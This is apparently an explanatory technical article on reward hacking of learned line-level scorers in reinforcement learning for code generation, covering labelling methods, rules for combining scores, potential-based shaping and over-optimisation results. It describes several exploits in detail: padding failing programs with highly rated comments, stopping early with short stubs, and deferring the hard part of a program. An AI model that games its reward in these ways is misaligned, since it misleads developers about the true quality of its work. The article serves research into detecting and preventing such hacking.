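# Reward hacking of learned line-level rewards in code generation

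## How a line-level scorer is trained and used

Language models write programs one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model has learned from existing code, developers often improve it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes many programs, an automatic procedure gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the token choices that led to high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing the next token.

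For code, the reward usually comes from running the finished program. A line-level scorer, or line scorer, supplies rewards earlier. It is a second learned model that reads the program written so far and rates each new line, and the policy receives a small reward for each highly rated line. The scorer learned from a limited set of examples and never runs the code it rates, so some of its ratings are wrong. The policy might therefore collect more reward by writing lines that the scorer overrates, without writing better programs.

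### Reward from unit tests

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the output. *ReCode* (2025) describes CodeRL (2022) and PPOCoder (2023) as early systems that based rewards on such tests, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as now standard. The simplest version gives a program 1 if it passes every test for its problem and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, a single number for the finished answer.

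Training depends on differences in reward between programs, but on hard problems the reward hardly varies. Li and colleagues had the policy write 16 programs for each problem. In their main setting, a program's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens, was its reward minus the average of the 16 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If one program passes, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each failure is about −0.26. If none passes, every reward equals the average, so all 16 advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

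A single score at the end also doesn't identify which line is at fault. One wrong comparison can make a fifteen-line function fail, and training then lowers the probability of all fifteen lines alike.

Both complaints are reasons to use dense reward, meaning reward at many points in an answer or at least in finer gradations. Developers can reward the share of tests passed, or they can train a model to produce the dense reward. Li and colleagues found that the first option did not reliably beat all-or-nothing reward. For the second, *Beyond Binary* (2026) notes that the learned ratings can diverge from what developers want and take extra computation to produce.

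### From sampled programs to line labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a process reward model as a reward model that scores every step of a chain of reasoning. A line scorer is a process reward model whose steps are lines of code. Training one requires programs with a label on every line, and labelling enough programs by hand is too expensive. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the policy and unit tests to produce the labels.

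The policy first writes a complete program for a problem. The software cuts the program after a given line and keeps the prefix, which is everything through that line. The policy then writes up to K new continuations of the prefix (K was 20), and the software runs each resulting program on the tests. The prefix is completable and gets the label +1 if at least one program passes every test, and it gets −1 if all K fail.

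Testing every prefix this way would be slow, so Dai and colleagues look for the first bad line by binary search. In their example, a program of five lines, the search starts in the middle, with the prefix of three lines. One of its continuations passes, so the first bad line, if there is one, must be line 4 or line 5. The search then tests the prefix of four lines. None of its continuations passes, so line 4 is the first bad line. The prefixes ending at lines 1, 2 and 3 get +1, and those ending at lines 4 and 5 get −1. The search tests two prefixes with at most 40 continuations, instead of five prefixes with up to 100. The saving grows with length, since a program of 100 lines needs tests of at most seven prefixes.

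The shortcut assumes that a program's labels switch from +1 to −1 only once. This would be true if each label recorded whether a correct completion exists, because if a long prefix can be completed correctly, so can every shorter prefix of that program. But the labels come from only 20 samples, and the policy may fail on a shorter prefix yet succeed on a longer one that already contains an idea it seldom finds unaided.

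A label of −1 is therefore weaker evidence of a bad prefix than it looks. If the policy completes a prefix correctly one time in ten, the chance that 20 independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. That chance rises to 36% at one time in twenty and 82% at one time in a hundred. On hard problems, many sound prefixes will get a −1 because the policy is not yet good enough to finish them. Labels can also err in the opposite direction, because a +1 means only that the policy could still reach a correct solution after the line, so a pointless line keeps the label of the useful line before it.

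Dai and colleagues collected their labels on a training set of roughly 30,000 coding problems. They sampled programs from four evenly spaced checkpoints of an earlier reinforcement learning run, so that the data would include both the clumsier and the more skilled programs that a policy produces during training. They got the best results from a scorer trained only on programs that failed at first but had a completable prefix. These programs contain both good and bad lines.

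The last step trains a model to read the problem and a prefix and output a number, minimising the squared difference between that number and the label. This teaches the model to predict the average label, so if a fraction q of similar prefixes in the data carry +1 and the rest carry −1, the ideal score is 2q − 1. A score of 0.5 then means that about three in four such prefixes were completable. This estimate applies to text that resembles the training data. Tests helped determine the labels, but once the scorer is in use, no program is run to check its ratings.

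PRL-Coder (Ye et al., 2025) gets line labels another way, by compiling mutated versions of a program, according to *RM-RF* (2026). The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) separates labels that estimate a step's value, the chance of reaching a right answer from there, from labels for whether the step itself is correct. Continuation sampling produces value labels. A correct line can still lower the chance of success, for instance by committing the program to an approach that the policy cannot complete.

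It is also unclear whether the line is the right unit to score. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) marked the places where a code-writing model gave a low probability to the token it chose, on the theory that these are the real decision points. In the paper's data, 80% of those places were in comments, though comments made up only 19% of the tokens, and most of those comments planned the code that followed. Newlines are a convenient place to attach scores, but many of the choices that determine whether a program works may be made in comments, which are never executed.

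### Ranking answers, starting the value model, rewarding the policy

Developers can use a trained scorer without training anything on its scores. The policy writes n programs, the scorer rates the steps in each, and the software keeps the program with the best overall rating. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu et al.) ranks programs by their lowest step score. It also uses the scorer to choose among the most likely next tokens wherever the policy is unsure.

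*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that picking the best of n answers can carry optimisation too far, just as reinforcement learning can. But selection can shift the distribution of answers only by a limited amount. The paper measures this shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the best of n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and only 5.9 for a thousand. Every candidate still comes from the unchanged policy, so later candidates will be no better adapted to the scorer's mistakes than earlier ones.

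The scorer has a second use, but only in algorithms that train a value model alongside the policy. The value model predicts, from each prefix, the return, which is the total reward still to come. Training compares the actual return with this prediction and reinforces whatever did better than predicted. Continuation sampling already gives a crude estimate of the return, so Dai and colleagues initialized the value model with the scorer's weights. The reward is still the test result. If the value model overrates a prefix, the return falls short of the prediction, and in the simplest form of the calculation the tokens after that prefix get less credit. Common refinements let some of the value model's errors affect the credit for earlier tokens, but training reduces these errors by repeatedly refitting the model to the current policy's actual returns.

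When the line scores are used as rewards, training makes any text that raises them more probable, whether or not the text deserves its rating. Suppose a few sampled programs contain a kind of line that the scorer overrates. The update makes such lines slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of them for the next update to reinforce. A frozen scorer will keep overrating them throughout training. Gao and colleagues observed that each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and that without a penalty the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A scorer that ranks programs well may therefore still be unsafe to train on. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, step-level scorers are often better than whole-answer scorers at selection, but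 their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

### The training objective

Write U for the unit-test reward of a program with n lines, and s₁ to sₙ for the rewards that the scorer's ratings contribute at the ends of those lines. Training with a line scorer then maximises the average, over problems and sampled programs, of

U + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The weight λ sets how much the line rewards count. The KL penalty, with its own weight β, penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. For a single token, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, so a token that the policy has made ten times as probable adds a penalty of 2.3β. The penalty is meant to keep the policy near text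 on which the scorer's ratings are reliable.

Dai and colleagues set λ to 0.25 for programs that fail the tests and to 0.025 for programs that pass. They wanted the scorer to help when the tests give no guidance and to have little influence once a solution exists. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends basing the reward on execution and using learned step rewards only as an addition. However, when every sampled program fails, U is zero for all of them, so apart from the KL penalty, only the line scores determine which programs the update favours. The scorer therefore has the most control on problems where the test results provide no check on its scores.

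Most of the optimising is done with one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Dai and colleagues used and which trains a value model as its baseline. A token's advantage is the return from that point on minus the value model's prediction. If the lines of the earlier five-line program bring rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, −0.7 and −0.8, the return from line 4 onward is −1.5, leaving λ and the penalty aside. If the value model predicted +1.2 at that point, the advantage at the start of line 4 is −2.7, and the update makes the policy less likely to begin the line that way. The unit-test reward alone could not have singled out line 4 so directly. PPO also clips its updates, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage calls for, that batch of programs pushes it no further. Clipping limits the size of one update, but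 many small updates can still change the policy greatly.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no value model, so there is none to initialise from a scorer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced the method. Its baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that paper. The advantages of +3.9 and −0.26 in the unit-test example were calculated with GRPO. For step rewards, *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the mean of all step scores in the group from each score, divides by their standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the results from its own step to the end of the answer. The formula is not specific to mathematics, so lines of code can replace reasoning steps. The paper also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss function. Some later work drops the penalty, as Li and colleagues did in their runs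 with test rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the weight λ on the line scores. When every program in a group fails, only the line scores vary, so a small λ shrinks the scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, which the division removes. A small λ therefore does not reduce the scorer's influence on these hard problems, except through the constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

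### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

A line score is a proxy reward, a learned number that stands in for something harder to measure. The true reward is the quality it stands for, here whether the program is correct. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising the true reward, or while lowering it. Over-optimisation happens over a whole training run, when the policy optimises the proxy so far that the true reward falls while the proxy still rises. Gao and colleagues connect over-optimisation to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

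Reward hacking can occur without over-optimisation, which requires the pass rate to fall. A policy that pads correct programs with harmless, highly rated lines is hacking the reward even if its programs pass as often as before. Dai and colleagues report that training with their scorer raised pass rates, but also that the policy could exploit the scorer until they changed how they computed the line rewards, so even a run that ends with a higher pass rate can contain hacking.

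Unit tests only approximate correctness, and a policy can exploit them too, for example by writing code that fits only the supplied test cases. This is different from fooling a learned scorer, though both can occur in one run. Tests make it easier to detect when a policy is fooling the scorer. Gao and colleagues studied rewards based on human preferences, where measuring the true reward means paying people to judge answers, so they had to use a large "gold" reward model instead. In code generation, the training software runs the tests anyway, and plotting the average line score alongside the pass rate on unseen problems during training shows whether the two curves diverge. The final pass rate alone, even if it has improved, doesn't show whether the policy did better earlier in the run.

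## Theory: which programs each rule for combining line scores favours

The training objective gives a reward sᵢ at the end of each line, and developers can compute sᵢ from the scorer's ratings in several ways. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) write the standard step-level objective as a sum of the step scores. Developers can instead reward the mean score, the lowest score, or the change in score from one line to the next. These rules favour different programs even if the scorer reproduces its training labels perfectly, so reward hacking can occur even when the scorer makes no mistakes.

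### One program under four rules

In an invented example, a ten-line program goes wrong at line 3 and never recovers. A perfect scorer gives +1 to each of the first two lines and −1 to each of the other eight, so the sum is −6, the mean is −0.6 and the minimum is −1. The change rule also needs a score for the empty program, which is +1 here because a correct solution is still possible. Under that rule, line 3 contributes −2 and every other line contributes 0, so the total is −2.

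The table compares this program with a correct one and with some altered versions. Only the correct program passes its tests. The figures are calculated for illustration, not measured.

| Program | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ten lines | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong from line 3 | −6 | −0.6 | −1 | −2 |
| Same, with twenty comments on top, each scoring +1 | 14 | 0.47 | −1 | −2 |
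| Same, with twenty comments on top, each scoring 0 | −6 | −0.2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cut off after line 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When line scores are summed, adding twenty comments raises the broken program's score from −6 to 14, above the correct program's 10. Each comment scores +1 because it leaves the prefix completable. Blank lines or unused assignments would also score +1, so scoring comments 0 would prevent only one kind of padding.

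Adding the test reward does not necessarily rank the correct program above the padded one. Dai and colleagues weight line scores by 0.25 for failing programs and 0.025 for passing ones. If the line scores were simply summed, these weights would give the padded program 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 and the correct one 1 + 0.025 × 10 = 1.25. Twelve comments would be enough to put the padded program ahead.

The sum also rewards a policy for putting off the hard part of a program. A 100-line program whose fatal mistake comes at line 99 scores 98 − 2 = 96. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where a bonus that recurs at every step can favour longer runs or delay their end.

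Dividing by the number of lines, as Dai and colleagues did, caps the total at 1. An extra line then raises the mean only if it scores above the current mean. Adding twenty comments that score +1 therefore leaves a perfect program's score at 1 but raises the broken program's to 0.47. If the comments score 0, they raise the broken program's score to −0.2 and lower the correct program's from 1 to 0.33. A neutral score therefore discourages comments in good programs but still rewards adding them to bad ones.

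One advantage of the mean is that no failing program can outrank a passing one. With the weights above, line scores can add at most 0.25 to a failing program, while a passing program always receives at least 0.975. Padding can still change the ranking among failing programs, which the line scores were supposed to improve.

The minimum is immune to padding, because adding good lines can't raise the lowest score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that summing credit is a primary cause of hacking with process reward models, and that the minimum-based rule in the training method PURE substantially reduces it. But the minimum gives the policy no credit for progress, since a program that fails at line 3 and one that fails at line 9 both score −1. A single comment, scored as neutral, would also drop a correct program from 1 to 0 unless the developer leaves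 comments out of the calculation.

Neither the mean nor the minimum penalises a program for stopping early. If the broken program is cut off after line 2, it scores +1 under both rules, the same as the correct program, because the label depends on whether a prefix can be completed, not on whether it is complete. A policy that never makes mistakes would score the same whether it stopped or continued, but a fallible policy risks a −1 with every further line, so stopping is the safer way to keep a high score.

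The test reward counteracts this only if the policy passes often enough. Suppose the policy writes the correct ten-line program with probability p and the broken one otherwise. Under the mean rule with the same weights, a pass receives a reward of 1.025 and a failure −0.15, while the two-line stub always receives 0.25. Ignoring the KL penalty, the stub has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 34%.

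### Paying for the change in score

Write Φ₀ for the score of the empty program and Φᵢ for the score after line i. Under the change rule, line i earns Φᵢ − Φᵢ₋₁, and ten lines earn

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ₁₀ − Φ₉) = Φ₁₀ − Φ₀.

When each line's reward is its score minus the previous line's score, every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the total. Suppose twenty comments sit between lines of code that score +1. If the comments also score +1, each gets a reward of 0. If they score 0, the first gets −1, the next nineteen get 0, and the first line of code after them gets +1, which offsets the −1.

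The last score does not cancel, which leaves two loopholes. The stub and the correct program both total 0. If comments score 0, adding a comment at the end of the broken program raises its total from −2 to −1.

One more reward fixes both problems. When the program ends, the training software sets the finished program's score to 0 and adds the difference, 0 − Φ₁₀, as a final reward. This is +1 for the broken program and −1 for the correct one. Every program's line rewards now total −Φ₀, here −1, whether the policy pads it, cuts it short or finishes with a comment, so only the test reward still ranks the programs.

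Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result behind this, known as the potential-based shaping theorem. It concerns a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. For a language model the state is the prefix and the action is the next piece of text. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. For a move from state s to state s′, the developer adds the reward

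F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count (γ is 1 in the ten-line example). Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is then optimal without it, and the reverse also holds. Ng and colleagues showed that this form is necessary as well: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the developer can assume more about the environment.

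The theorem explained an earlier failure. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few states. Each move has a reward of −1, and a move in the right direction adds 3, so one step forward and one step back give a total of 1. With potentials, the step back also loses 3, so the total is −2, the same as without the extra reward. A program only grows, so it cannot return to an earlier prefix, but it can gain lines that leave its chance of success unchanged. When line scores are summed, those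 lines add to the total reward, as the circles did.

The guarantee requires the shaping reward at the end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping changes the return of an N-step episode by γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but Φ(s_N) depends on what the agent did. In his example, one final state has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another has reward 100 and potential 10. The agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but he showed that this fails because the potential of the state before that move remains in the total. The change rule has the same defect if it omits the shaping reward at the end. His condition also applies to answers cut off by a length limit, so the potential must be 0 wherever the text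 stops.

When that condition is met, the guarantee holds even if the scorer is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that a wrong potential leaves the order of policies unchanged, and cites a 2012 proof that the optimal policies stay optimal even if the potential changes during training. In principle, a developer could retrain a line scorer midway through training without creating a new exploit.

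The drawback is that the scorer can only affect how fast the policy learns, not which program is best, so it cannot make up for tests that miss a bug. Even its help on unsolved problems is temporary. Suppose no sampled program ever passes. Including the scorer's end-of-program reward, the return is −1 from just before line 3 of the broken program and +1 from just after it. While the value model still predicts 0 everywhere, the −2 reward at line 3 is lower than predicted, and PPO can penalize that line immediately. Once the value model has learned the true returns, the prediction error is −2 + 1 − (−1) = 0, and PPO no longer gets a signal against that line.

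Giving the algorithm a better starting estimate has the same effect. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates include the potential. Dai and colleagues did something very similar when they started PPO's value model from the scorer's weights. However, the proof covers simpler algorithms than PPO, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming the equivalence holds for neural networks or arbitrary learning rules.

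GRPO can also undo the cancellation, because the step-reward formula in DeepSeekMath subtracts the average of all the individual rewards in the group from each one before adding them up. For example, a group might contain the broken program, with ten line rewards and one end reward, and a version padded with comments that score +1, with thirty line rewards and one end reward. Each program's rewards total −1, so the average over all 42 rewards is about −0.048. Subtracting this negative average adds 0.048 to each reward, which brings the short program to −0.48 and the padded one to +0.48, so the longer program is favoured again. To keep the guarantee, a developer would have to compare whole-program totals or use another baseline that does not depend on the number of lines.

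### What the completable-prefix label misses

All these calculations assume that the label itself is sound. For code there are reasons to doubt it.

In Python, a second definition of a function replaces the first, so a continuation can often ignore a bad prefix and rewrite the whole solution under the same name. Only certain prefixes cannot be fixed this way, such as those with a syntax error, an endless loop or wrong output already printed. If any other prefix is labelled −1, the completing policy either did not start again or could not solve the problem when it did.

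The label therefore depends on which policy completes the prefix. A stronger policy repairs more prefixes, so more of the same lines get a +1 label. If the policy always recovered, every line would score +1, and the sum would equal the number of lines.

A line that repairs an earlier mistake can get the wrong label. Suppose line 3 contains a mistake, line 7 corrects it, and an unrelated mistake at line 9 makes the program fail. Dai and colleagues' binary search begins near the middle of the program. If all 20 continuations from that point fail, the search traces the failure back to line 3 and labels line 3 and every later line −1, including the correction. A scorer trained on such examples will score corrections too low.

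A prefix also needs only one successful continuation out of 20 to be labelled +1. If the policy has a 90% chance of completing a prefix correctly, the label is almost always +1 and the ideal score is about 1. The ideal score is still 0.76 when the chance is 10%, and drops to −0.64 when it is 1%. A line that cuts the chance of success from 90% to 10% therefore lowers the ideal score by only 0.24, while a line that cuts it from 10% to 1% lowers the score by 1.4. Using the share of successful continuations as the label would remove this distortion, but the label would still depend on the completer.

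That dependence can mislead training even if the scores are exact and all answers have the same length. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives an example with two choices in a row. The first is between approaches B and C. After B, a good second choice earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. After C, a good second choice earns 2/3 and a bad one earns 1/2. The scores are Q-values, meaning the expected return after a choice if a given policy finishes the job. In this example, that policy always makes the worse second choice, so opening with B scores 0 and opening with C scores 1/2.

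The best answer through B has scores of 0 and 1, which sum to 1. The best answer through C has scores of 1/2 and 2/3, which sum to 7/6. Maximising the sum therefore selects C and gives a true reward of 2/3 instead of 1. Maximising the mean also selects C, because both answers have two steps, and so does maximising the minimum, which is 0 for B and 1/2 for C. In code, B might be an efficient algorithm that the labelling policy usually gets wrong, and C a slow one that it handles fairly well.

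Rewarding improvement fixes the example. Jia and colleagues subtract from each Q-value the expected return under the same policy before the choice, which gives the policy's advantage function. The line scores become 0 and 1 for B and 1/2 and 1/6 for C, and their totals, 1 and 2/3, equal the true rewards. They proved that this works for the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, because a new policy's total advantage is its true return minus a constant. When the only reward comes at the end, a line's advantage is the change it makes to expected success, so this is the change rule with exact values for Φ.

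A learned estimate of the advantage offers weaker protection against reward hacking. Jia and colleagues' bound on the resulting loss grows with the number of steps, the estimation error, and how far the new policy strays from the data. A model that directly outputs an advantage for each line can therefore overestimate many lines in a row, and these errors add up. Subtracting consecutive scores from a single scorer is safer because the errors in the intermediate scores cancel when the differences are summed.

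### Whether training needs step rewards at all

A developer could avoid these problems by rewarding only the test result. For offline training, where all the data are collected beforehand, Jia and colleagues use their main theorem to challenge the usual objection that learning from one number per program must take far more data.

Their method fits a step-reward function whose sum over each answer matches that answer's total reward, then trains on the fitted step rewards as if someone had measured them. For any new policy, the error in its estimated return is at most of the order of

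H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / N).

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of answers in the data, |R| the number of candidate reward functions (one of which must be the true one), and δ the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the data-collecting policy to reach a given state and take a given action there. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Those factors can still be large. In this bound, doubling H multiplies the amount of data needed by eight, even if C stays the same.

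C will rarely stay the same for programs. The theorem is useful where many different histories lead to the same state, as with positions on a game board. A language model's state is the entire text so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related method, that C is then essentially the ratio of the probabilities of whole answers. If a new policy makes each line of a ten-line program twice as likely, the whole program becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. If the policy writes a kind of line that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. A policy would use such lines to exploit a learned scorer. The equivalence of the two kinds of reward is therefore much less secure for code than the main result suggests.

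*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives how much data is needed for objectives that combine step rewards in more general ways. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares step labels with final answers for a different task, learning a verifier that judges whether a chain of reasoning reaches the right answer. In its example of a legal compliance assistant, step supervision requires an expert or a process reward model to mark each of twelve reasoning steps, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict.

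Training on outcomes alone may also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that writes an analysis of a piece of reasoning and then predicts whether the result is right. If its predictions are accurate, the analysis must contain information about the individual steps, unless a shortcut reveals the outcome or the outcome depends only weakly on whether each step is correct. Good tests make shortcuts harder, but code that overwrites earlier mistakes weakens the link between steps and outcome.

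These results weaken the claim that outcome rewards are hopelessly inefficient, but they don't show that step rewards are useless. In practice, outcome rewards still give GRPO nothing to learn from when every program in a group fails.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

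J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π then improves the proxy but worsens the true result. Unlike the usual sense of reward hacking, this definition excludes padding a correct program with harmless lines, because padding leaves J₁ unchanged.

The mean rule meets the definition, although it never scores a failing program above a passing one. Suppose policy π always writes the two-line stub, while policy π′ writes a passing program 10% of the time and the broken ten-line program otherwise. With Dai and colleagues' weights, π has a higher average proxy reward than π′ (0.25 versus −0.03) but a lower pass rate (0 versus 10%). The reversal comes from averaging over the programs each policy writes.

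Averaging also explains why safe proxies are so rare. Skalse and colleagues studied the set of all stochastic policies, which choose at random with any probabilities. They proved that a proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies with a high proxy reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help.

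Unhackable rewards are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. In one example, a robot either cleans or skips each of three equally valuable rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

A language model falls between these cases. It samples tokens at random, but its parameters cannot set the probability of every token after every prefix independently, so the set of policies it can represent may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. The result is still a strong reason to expect that a learned line score is hackable. Potential-based shaping is an exception because it shifts every policy's return on a problem by the same constant, which preserves the policies' order. The tests are then the proxy, so shaping is only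 as safe as they are.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states a less demanding condition, which concerns only the best behaviour under each reward. Maximising the step rewards is safe if every action with the highest cumulative step reward also gives the best outcome. A strict reversal violates this condition, as when the sum favours the padded program, and so does a tie like the one between the stub and the correct program under the mean. Adding the test reward breaks that tie, so the best policy under the combined reward always writes the correct program.

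But training can reinforce only what the current policy writes, so it does not go straight to the best policy. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the correct program and the stub both score above average, and which becomes common faster depends on how often the policy already writes each. Long comments are common in ordinary code, so a policy will probably write padding early in training, but it may almost never stop after two lines. A real scorer might also give twenty comments in a row a low score because its training data contained nothing similar.

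The theory shows which exploits would raise the reward, but not whether a policy will find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They propose that future work weight each reversal by the probability that optimisation encounters it. Estimating that probability requires training runs.

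## Controlled experiments on over-optimising a learned reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of human judges, which makes controlled experiments on over-optimisation possible. The gold model's score is the true reward by definition, and software can compute it for any answer at any time.

### The gold-reward design

Gao and colleagues used the setting of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed written instructions. The policy wrote a response to a request in ordinary language, and a reward model gave the whole response one score. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.2 billion in most runs. The policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the better one in each pair. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for validation, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict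 the gold model's choices.

The researchers then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked the gold score, which they never used as a reward. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, because in this setting the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. To compare models, they shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

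*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the same design to test combined reward models. It explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies in order to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

Gold scores on a single question change erratically as the number of candidates grows, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. One question in the experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 candidates, the answer ranked highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 candidates, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

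### The two curves

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n sampling they fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets how quickly the true reward rises at the start, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) Both α and β depend on the proxy and differ between methods.

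With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 for a reinforcement learning run, the curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. There, log d = 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, so d is about 10.3. The curve returns to zero where log d = 1/0.3, so d is about 28.

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |
| 28 | 786 | 0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.27 |

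Most of the gain comes early. At d = 5, the policy has already reached 84% of its peak reward, with less than a quarter of the KL divergence it has at the peak. Past the peak, the reward falls at an increasing rate.

Under this formula, the true reward returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β. Since the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore be back at its starting quality near step 2,700.

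With the same invented values, the best-of-n curve peaks at a d of only 1.67, which corresponds to about 43 candidates, and returns to zero at about 180,000 candidates. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning still used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. A safe KL limit for one method therefore can't be used to set the limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

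The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because the alternatives either predicted later results less well or needed an extra parameter, but it cannot hold at the start of training because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

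### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If an optimiser selects responses with high proxy scores, the expected share of the gain that is real equals

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The proxy then promises too much, but the true reward never goes down.

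Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. A line scorer could fail in the same way if, for example, well-commented prefixes in its data were usually completable.

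### How the scorer, its data and the policy move the curve

Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxy grew. In the invented example, even a small reduction in β, from 0.3 to 0.25, moves the peak from d = 10.3 to 20.1 and raises the best true reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

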